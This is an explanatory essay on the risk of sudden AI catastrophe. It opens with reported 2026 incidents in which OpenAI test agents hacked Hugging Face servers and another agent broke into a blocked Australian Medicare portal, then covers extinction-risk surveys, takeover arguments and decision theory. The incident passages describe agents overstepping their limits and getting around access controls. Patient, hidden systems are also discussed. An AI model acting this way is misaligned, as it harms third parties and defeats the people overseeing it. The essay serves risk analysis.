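In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarises METR's independent review, which found that about 700 agents took part over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The agents were trying to get past a common test of hacking ability. CyberScoop reports that most of the activity came from an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

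The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The lasting damage seems to have been small. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to the test, according to security expert Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

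Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack by autonomous agents. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July, though accounts differ about when it began. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July but didn't yet know its own agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, while investigating suspicious activity on its own systems.

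OpenAI shut off the access the agents had gained and asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune (2026) later noted that OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July, so they couldn't examine the earlier warning signs that Axios reports. On 26 August OpenAI published its own report, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which recommends that prevention, detection and damage control not depend on one another.

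The second incident happened earlier, on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent was looking up Australian public spending on medicines during another internal test. A government portal for Medicare statistics blocked its access to some information, and the agent broke in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

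OpenAI found the intrusion in August, during a review it had started because of the July attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said it had needed time to validate and investigate the facts. The Australian government then set up a taskforce to investigate.

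| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Attack began | 9 July, in Fortune's timeline | 18 June |
| First known detection | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | August, by OpenAI |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | August |
| Delay before the victim knew of the attack | At most a week | 12 weeks |

### Were these warning shots?

Both failures came to light while they were still easy to survive. Hugging Face noticed within a week, and Fortune reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, which gave defenders many chances to detect them. The July attack led OpenAI to search for similar cases, and it found one. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing.

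Earlier warning shots have led to lasting changes. Schneier compares the July attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that escaped and disrupted much of the early internet. Within weeks, the US government funded a permanent team to coordinate responses to such incidents.

The delays support a more worrying reading. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's own systems had failed to detect the Medicare intrusion, and its investigation would examine why. If anyone had spotted it in June, OpenAI would have had three weeks' warning before the July attack. Australia did not know about the intrusion for 12 weeks, more than half of the five months that Sable spends preparing in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show further delays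 in Canberra after the government knew.

We can learn little from either reading about a system that aims to do serious harm. These agents were looking for answers to tests, so the small amount of damage may reflect their goals more than their abilities. A system trying to hide would probably be harder to detect. But breaking into computers is very different from killing people on a large scale, and neither incident shows that the agents could have done that.

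Imperfect detection is more useful when systems fail often. If people discover only one intrusion in five, they have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of discovering at least one of ten separate intrusions, but only a 20% chance if there is just one. Even poor defenders will therefore usually catch careless systems that fail often. They usually would not catch Christiano's patient systems, which would behave well until the one occasion that mattered.

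## How likely is it, and what do the estimates measure?

Nobody seems to have surveyed experts about the chance that a single actor will cause a sudden catastrophe. Participants in the well-known surveys and forecasting tournaments answer a broader question, usually about human extinction or mass death from AI, nuclear weapons or disease by a certain date. In these forecasts, deaths that build up over several years count as much as deaths within an hour.

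The answers are therefore upper limits for the sudden case. Someone who gives AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 can't consistently give it a 4% chance of doing so suddenly. The figure for sudden extinction depends on how likely the person thinks it is that an extinction caused by AI would be sudden. If that chance is 10%, the 3% becomes 0.3%, and if it is 90%, it becomes 2.7%. Counting only attacks by a single actor would lower the figure further.

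The limit holds only for the cause, outcome and period that the forecast covers. A forecast of extinction from AI puts no limit on the chance of a biological attack by a cult, or of a blackout that disables most countries but leaves billions alive. A forecast also limits only what the forecaster can consistently believe, and the forecaster may be wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, counts 89 superforecasters, 32 AI experts and 48 experts on other risks. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate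 forecasts. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, the same threshold as in the survivor arithmetic above.

| Cause of human extinction by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert on that cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Both groups thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, but the experts' estimates for both causes were seven or eight times higher than the other group's. The experts on other risks put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, as did a separate sample of 912 college graduates.

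*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" after months of argument. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written before the tournament, explains why tournaments are poorly suited to this subject. Forecasters improve by finding out whether they were right, but they would have to wait decades to find out about a forecast for 2100, and no short-run event is a good substitute.

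Neither group is an obvious authority. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers, which may raise the experts' median estimate. The superforecasters earned their title by accurately predicting events within the next year or so, and that skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

Mandel also reports figures by cause from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In July 2023 its users put the chance that AI would be the cause of a global catastrophe, if one happened, at 41%. They gave 33% to nuclear war, 27% to biotechnology, 5% to climate change or attempts to control the climate, and 3% to nanotechnology. These add up to 109%, so they can't all be right if each catastrophe has one cause. The 3% still matters here because nanotechnology is the one proposed weapon that could strike nearly everyone at the same moment. But some users may have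 counted an attack by an AI with nanotechnology under AI.

### What have the forecasters learned since?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, while experts had given 24.6%.

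This is a reason to trust the 0.38% less, but it doesn't tell us how much to raise it. A superforecaster who thought AI was harmless because it would stay weak should now be more worried, but one who already expected powerful AI by 2100, and thought people would control it, has learned much less from its early arrival. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check, once the questions about 2030 have answers, whether the people who predict best over five to eight years also hold different views about existential risk (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

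The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for two possible futures. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the estimated chance of an AI-related catastrophe is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the estimates are 1%, 5% and 10%. In that second future, the median estimate for such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%.

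The 3% estimate from 2022 is for extinction, while the 10% estimate from 2026 assumes rapid progress and is for a disaster that could leave more than seven billion survivors. The increase therefore does not show that experts have become more alarmed.

The panel's written reasons are more directly relevant to the sudden case. Some forecasters doubted that a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because they expected smaller accidents to provoke strict rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. But an attacker who prepares in secret tries to avoid giving any such warning, so the prospect of strict rules lowers the probability of a sudden catastrophe much less than that of a gradual one.

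### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run a large survey of AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. It collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

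The main question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In the previous round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, the median was 5%. The mean in that round was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

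The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in their answers can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. Across all versions of the question in the new survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If a few more had chosen 5%, the median would have been below 10%.

The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. Researchers in the same survey thought there was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task, and do it more cheaply, by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098, which is 56 years later, though the two questions describe nearly the same thing. AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the gap. Wording can presumably also have a large effect on estimates of the probability of extinction.

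Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. A low response rate may also bias the result, though the direction isn't obvious.

"Catastrophic" is an even broader term than "extinction or disempowerment". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. A loss of $100 billion with no deaths would count as catastrophic, so this result isn't necessarily worse than those of the other surveys.

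| Survey | What counts | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |
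| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

### Individual estimates

Personal estimates often come with conditions that people leave out when repeating them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him accurately, but its summary at the top changes the period to "this decade", which has only about four years left.

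*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% but set no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. We can't tell from these numbers whether Williams is more pessimistic than Irving or just expects regulation to work.

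Irving's figure comes from a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% in the same series, and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, notes that Palisade considers the sample unrepresentative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and many of the interviewees work on safety. A poll from February 2026 has the same problem. Its 59 respondents, who were due to attend a meeting on existential risk, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but people who thought the risk was 0.1% would mostly have chosen other careers and so would not have been polled.

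The figure 10% comes up often. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". But International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." His 10% seems more like a way of saying the danger is serious than the result of a calculation. When Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, their median answer was also 10%. He thinks they were probably repeating what people had written, including the published polls, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

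### From 2.6% to near-certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue with near certainty that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Because this claim is conditional, a reader who fully accepted it and thought there was a 50% chance of somebody building superintelligence that way would put the overall risk at about 50%.

Their main reason is that training rewards behaviour without determining the goals that produce it. Evolution selected our ancestors for having children, but their descendants invented contraception. An AI that behaves well in training might likewise have other goals, and pursue them once it is capable enough to have better options. They also think a superintelligence would certainly win the resulting conflict.

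One critical review of the book puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. The reviewer gets there in five steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

1. Somebody builds superintelligent AI agents (90%).
2. Ordinary training fails to make them safe (30%).
3. Better methods also fail (30%).
4. People don't shut the work down after a near miss (40%).
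5. The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

The product, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, is about 2.6%. The reviewer assigns about another 8% to other ways AI might lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and considers even 2.6% alarmingly high.

The reviewer disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about the second and third steps. The reviewer thinks evolution is a poor comparison because it never aimed at anything, whereas developers deliberately reward friendly behaviour in many different situations. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour from a weak system is little evidence of how a much stronger one would behave. If they were right that ordinary training always fails, and the other steps stayed the same, the product would rise to 8.6%. If better methods also had only a 10% chance of working, the product would be 26%. The reviewer largely agrees with Yudkowsky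 and Soares on the fifth step, whether an AI could do it, and the evidence on weapons in the earlier sections bears most directly on that step.

The fourth step matters most for a sudden catastrophe. The reviewer expects an AI to try something terrible before it is strong enough to succeed, and thinks people would then probably stop. An AI that hides until it is ready would make no such failed attempt. If that lowered the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 10%, the reviewer's estimate would rise from 2.6% to 5.8%, but it would still include takeovers that kill nobody.

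### Starting from past events

Experienced forecasters often start with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and then adjust it. Superhuman AI has no close precedent, and Mandel calls it an extreme case of the "reference class problem", the difficulty of deciding which past events count as similar.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used several reference classes to estimate a starting probability that AI with general abilities beyond ours would cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and how he combined the data.

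| Class of past events | Average chance of extinction | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A far more intelligent species appears | 6.7% | Animals may die out for different reasons |
| People invent something threatening | 3.9% | Which inventions count is a matter of opinion |
| Current AI systems cause accidents | 0.07% | The estimate extrapolates from small accidents to billions of deaths |
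| A known danger, such as an asteroid, strikes | 0.005% | An asteroid can't plan |

The top figure is more than 1,000 times the bottom one. It also comes from a class that doesn't support the idea of a sudden strike, since that class includes the large animals that died out after people reached new continents, usually over centuries or longer.

The figure for inventions shows how a base rate can come from events that never happened. If people have made *n* threatening inventions and none has caused extinction, the method that Freitas-Groff used gives the next one a chance of

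0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

Seven such inventions would give about 6%, and 81 would give about 0.6%, close to the highest and lowest figures he obtained for this class. The 0.5 comes from a conventional assumption about the risk before there is any evidence. An equally respectable convention gives 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), which nearly doubles the estimate. Collecting more cases can't correct this, because people can only count inventions they have survived.

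Critics call the exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can choose the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts part of this criticism but thinks the range is still informative. For example, it shows that justifying a high starting figure requires relying heavily on the comparison with species. He also estimated that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources people now control. On these comparisons, AI gaining a great deal of power looks much more likely than AI killing everyone.

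### Five invented numbers

No survey gives the probability of a sudden extinction caused by a single actor, so we can only try to estimate it from its parts. Each row below is conditional on the rows above it, and all the percentages are invented.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actor capable of a worldwide strike exists this century | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| It wants to kill everyone | 10% | 15% | 25% |
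| It chooses a sudden strike over a slower method | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Nobody stops it | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| It leaves no survivors | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| **All five** | **0.003%** | **0.02%** | **0.3%** |

No single input in the high column is more than two and a half times the one in the low column. Two people could easily differ by that much and each think the other quite reasonable. Yet the results are about 1 in 31,000 and 1 in 320, nearly a hundredfold apart. (If many independent actors had the means, the second row would be the chance that at least one of them wanted to use it, as in the earlier calculation with 1,000 actors.)

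The estimate depends as much on how the outcome is defined as on the inputs. Without the last row, the table covers any sudden attack, including one that may leave survivors, and the middle figure rises from 0.02% to 0.4%. Much of the apparent disagreement about sudden catastrophe could come from some people picturing extinction and others picturing billions of deaths.

Someone who thinks the three columns are equally likely to be right should average their results, which gives an overall probability of about 0.11%. That is more than four times the middle figure, and nearly all of it comes from the high column. So someone who thinks the risk is probably tiny, but isn't sure, should give a higher number than their best guess.

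### Too many steps, or too good a story

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump about an even chance at each stage, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky later used this as his main example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

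Multiplying the probabilities is valid, but one mistake is to estimate each step without assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fourth should be higher. Similarly, an actor that has the means and the motive and chooses to strike probably expects to succeed, which is a reason to raise the probability in the fourth row of the table above.

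People are also reluctant to give any step a probability near 100%, so each extra step lowers the estimate. Suppose the true chance that nobody stops the attack is 30%. Someone might split this into nobody noticing the preparations, nobody believing the warnings and nobody acting in time. Each step would need a probability of about 67% for the product to stay at 30%. A cautious person who gave each one 40% would get about 6%. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. If three separate methods each had a 0.1% chance of working, the total would be about 0.3%, but someone who examined only one would miss two-thirds of it.

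The opposite error is the conjunction fallacy. A detailed story can't be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, but it often feels more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second group's average was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%, although a suspension alongside an invasion is only one of the ways a suspension could happen.

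A detailed scenario of sudden catastrophe can seem more likely than it is. Each detail added to the story of Sable, such as the researcher who takes the blame for the plague, makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need this plot to happen, only some plot with the same ending. Finding an implausible step in the story therefore doesn't refute their general claim, nor is being gripped by the story much evidence for it.

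Because the two errors push in opposite directions, it helps to estimate the risk both ways. A person might read a scenario and feel that the risk of sudden extinction is about 5%, then fill in the table and get 0.02%. The two numbers can't both be that person's real opinion. To get 5% from the table, all five steps, including the last, would need to average about 55%. The person would then have to explain how a strike that reaches everyone could have a roughly even chance of leaving nobody alive.

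## Does a small chance of an enormous loss justify action?

An estimate such as 0.02% doesn't tell anyone what to do. The usual next step is to work out an expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If something has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, it causes

8.2 billion × 0.000001 = 8,200

expected deaths a year. No actual year would have 8,200 deaths from this cause, because either nobody would die or everybody would. The figure is useful only for comparing the risk with others.

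The middle estimate in the previous section's invented table, 0.02% for this century, works out at about 22,000 expected deaths a year. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so on this comparison the risk is serious but not overwhelming.

Even the one-in-a-million risk would justify some spending. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. With 340 million Americans, completely removing a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing them all would be worth about $4.4 billion a year. But a programme that removed only 1% of the risk would be worth $44 million a year, and it is often very hard to know how much of a risk a programme removes.

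### Parfit's comparison

These sums count only people alive now. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference was between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because extinction would prevent all future lives, whereas the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

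Estimates of how many lives that could be are very rough. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US government, cites a figure of perhaps 80 trillion future people, nearly 10,000 times the present population. The table applies this figure to two outcomes from the previous section, and assumes that the survivors would recover from an attack that killed half of humanity.

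| Outcome this century | Invented probability | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected loss including future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden attack kills half of humanity | 0.4% | 16 million | 16 million |
| A sudden attack kills everyone | 0.02% | 1.6 million | 16 billion |

Someone who counts only present people should worry mostly about the attack that leaves survivors, while someone who counts future people as Parfit did should worry far more about extinction, although it is twenty times less likely. They might therefore want different precautions. But helping survivors rebuild matters a great deal on Parfit's view too, because even a 1% chance that they never recover would add 3.2 billion to the last column of the first row.

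Many people reject the last column. Willis and colleagues quote the political scientist Joseph Nye's complaint that this kind of reasoning creates a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Others base morality on justice or on duties to particular people, and may give priority to harms that are already happening. Their critics reply that it is parochial to care so little about people because they will live later. The dispute affects how much to spend, but the risk isn't negligible on either view, because 8.2 billion present people would also die.

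### What if the safety argument is wrong?

All of this assumes that somebody has the probability roughly right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that very low estimates are particularly unreliable. A scientific report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives the probability *if its argument is sound*. To get the actual probability, the reader also has to consider that the argument might be flawed:

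P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe would then be 1 in 1,000. The total is

(one in a billion × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ one in a million

which is a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

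The chance of a flaw in the report is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retraction. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life could depend on it. An argument can also fail because its theory is wrong or because its model leaves something out, which is how physicists came to underestimate the Castle Bravo bomb.

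The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is harder to estimate, and the total chance depends on it just as much. A bridge is usually still safe even if the argument for its safety contains an arithmetic error. If the chance of catastrophe when the argument fails were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would fall to about 2 in a billion.

Extra uncertainty can raise an estimate of one in a billion far more than it can lower it. A second independent argument for the same conclusion reduces this problem. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the original numbers, the total then falls to about two in a billion.

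Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference put the chance of this below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of their own reasoning. If the argument had a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and a disaster would then have a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is still tiny but at least 10²² times higher than the physicist's estimate. A better reason for confidence was that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and other bodies with even more energy for billions of years without destroying them.

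The same formula weakens claims of near-certainty. Suppose that building superintelligence with present methods has a 99% chance of killing everyone if Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is sound, and a 10% chance if it is flawed. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, the total risk is about 81%.

### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that expected-value calculations can fail for some catastrophes. According to his *dismal theorem*, which he developed for climate change, the expected loss has no upper limit under certain conditions.

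The theorem starts from the ordinary idea that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. If *C* is the share of today's consumption that people would have left, the value of an extra dollar to them is *C*^(−η), where the Greek letter eta (η) measures how quickly that value rises as people get poorer. When η is 2, people who are left with a tenth of what they have today value an extra dollar 100 times as much. The amount that we should give up now to guarantee them one more dollar is then

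*M* = β × E[*C*^(−η)]

where E means the expected value and β is a discount for the future. Whether *M* is finite depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the disasters get worse.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra dollar | Probability, falling fast | Value × probability | Probability, falling slowly | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
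| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The total stays close to 0.11 if the probabilities fall fast, because each worse disaster adds less than the one before. If they fall slowly, each worse disaster adds ten times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call this slow decline a fat tail. Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails when we have to learn about a danger from limited data, because a few observations can't rule out the extremes.

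He limited the possible loss by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, and showed that *M* rises without limit as that value increases. The answer then depends mostly on the value of civilisation and the probability of the very worst outcomes, and nobody can measure either. He didn't conclude that people should spend everything they have.

William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is very fat and an extra dollar is assumed to become infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if that assumption were true, since they accept small risks of death for modest gains. In his own climate model, ruinous losses occurred only if people also did nothing while the damage grew.

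Nordhaus's point about behaviour applies to any catastrophe and is a strong reason not to take the infinity literally. His point about people responding in time is weaker here, because a sudden catastrophe, by definition, leaves no time to respond. The theorem also gives no way to divide money between risks. If asteroids, engineered diseases and hostile AI all have fat tails, each seems to deserve unlimited spending.

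### Pascal's mugging

An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a quadrillion lives by magic if you hand it over. You think there is only one chance in a trillion that the stranger will do so. The expected benefit is still 1,000 lives, so you apparently ought to pay. If you are more sceptical, the stranger can promise to save more lives.

Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote a well-known version of it. Almost everyone thinks you should keep the wallet. The worry is that arguments about extinction also use an enormous number of lives to make up for a lack of evidence.

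The philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), defends the simplest solution, treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The difficulty is choosing the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a man of 56 would die in the next day. Monton sets his at about one in two quadrillion. A one-in-a-million risk would be negligible by Buffon's standard, even though it is about two billion times Monton's threshold.

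Any such line also lets people dismiss a risk by dividing it into smaller ones. A yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about 1 in 10,000 over a century. Someone who applies Buffon's line one year at a time will ignore the risk every year, even if the risk over the whole century would have been worth acting on.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) explains why ignoring small probabilities is harder to justify than it looks. *Fanaticism* here is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than any modest benefit that is certain. If you could save a million people for certain, a 99.9% chance of saving ten million would seem better. It would seem better still to multiply that chance by 0.999 again if the number you might save rose to a hundred million. After about 13,800 such exchanges, each apparently an improvement, you have given up the certainty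 of saving a million people for a one-in-a-million chance of saving an unimaginably large number.

You can avoid this conclusion only by refusing one of the exchanges or by denying that a series of improvements has to end in something better. Refusing an exchange means accepting that, at some point, no increase in the number of lives could make up for a very slight fall in the probability. Wilkinson finds that harder to accept than fanaticism. Many readers will trust their reaction to the mugger more than any of these principles. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

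Most decisions about catastrophe don't require a solution to Pascal's mugging. A ten-mile drive in the United States has roughly a one-in-eight-million chance of killing someone, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a seat belt. The problem is more serious when people assess a single action. Even if the risk of extinction is 1%, a particular donation might have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it. The case for that donation does rest on a tiny probability, although many small contributions together can have a good chance of making a difference, as with voting.

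### When more danger means less reason to act

David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) challenges the common conclusion that if the danger of extinction is high, reducing it is enormously valuable. Thorstad points out that if the danger stays high, humanity probably doesn't have a long future to save.

In his simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

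*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If we reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged, the gain is *f* × *v*, whatever the value of *r*. For example, halving this century's risk always gains half the value of one century.

| Risk in every century | Expected number of centuries left | Gain from halving this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | Half a century |
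| 1% | 99 | Half a century |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | Half a century |

A high risk makes the reduction larger, but it also makes the future that we save shorter, and the two effects cancel out exactly.

The result changes greatly if the danger is temporary. If this century's risk is 20% and every later century's is 0.01%, halving this century's risk is worth about 1,000 centuries. Many people who worry about AI believe something like this, because they expect a superintelligence that shared human values to protect us from most other dangers. Thorstad thinks this belief needs much more support than it usually gets. Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, for example, new dangers may keep appearing as long as people keep inventing things.

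His argument counts against claims that preventing catastrophe has astronomical value, but it doesn't weaken the ordinary case for protecting people alive today. Half a century of human life is worth a great deal, and a 10-percentage-point cut in the chance that 8.2 billion people die prevents 820 million expected deaths.

### Is the probability small?

Many of the people who fear AI most don't use any of this reasoning, because they put the risk at 10% or more. At 10%, the case for acting doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people or giving tiny probabilities special treatment.

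*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". It compares the warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and managers still had to make a decision. The paper argues that probabilities in risk management are often rough and contested, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

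The engineers, however, could point to damaged seals from earlier flights. There is much less such evidence that an AI could kill everyone, so the claimed probabilities may be wrong. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, but only a tiny chance of causing one suddenly, would still have to argue from a small probability to justify measures aimed specifically at the sudden kind.

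### Should we stop to be safe?

The precautionary principle is an alternative to adding up costs and benefits. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes it in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Very roughly, the principle is that decision-makers should not choose a policy with a high enough chance of causing very serious harm. The principle seems to support a ban on the most powerful AI systems.

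Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, rejects that conclusion. In Scientific American, he writes that shutting AI down makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits. He says people do care about them and should not give them up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe".

But a catastrophe can be highly uncertain without being unlikely, and a pause would only delay the benefits of AI. Suppose that advanced AI would save five million lives a year through better medicine. A ten-year pause would then lead to 50 million deaths, about the number expected from a 0.6% chance of killing everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the pause would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points. The five million is invented, and a pause might fail or simply move the work to another country. Still, the calculation shows that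 Vermeer's conclusion depends on a probability, and his team doubted that estimating one was useful.

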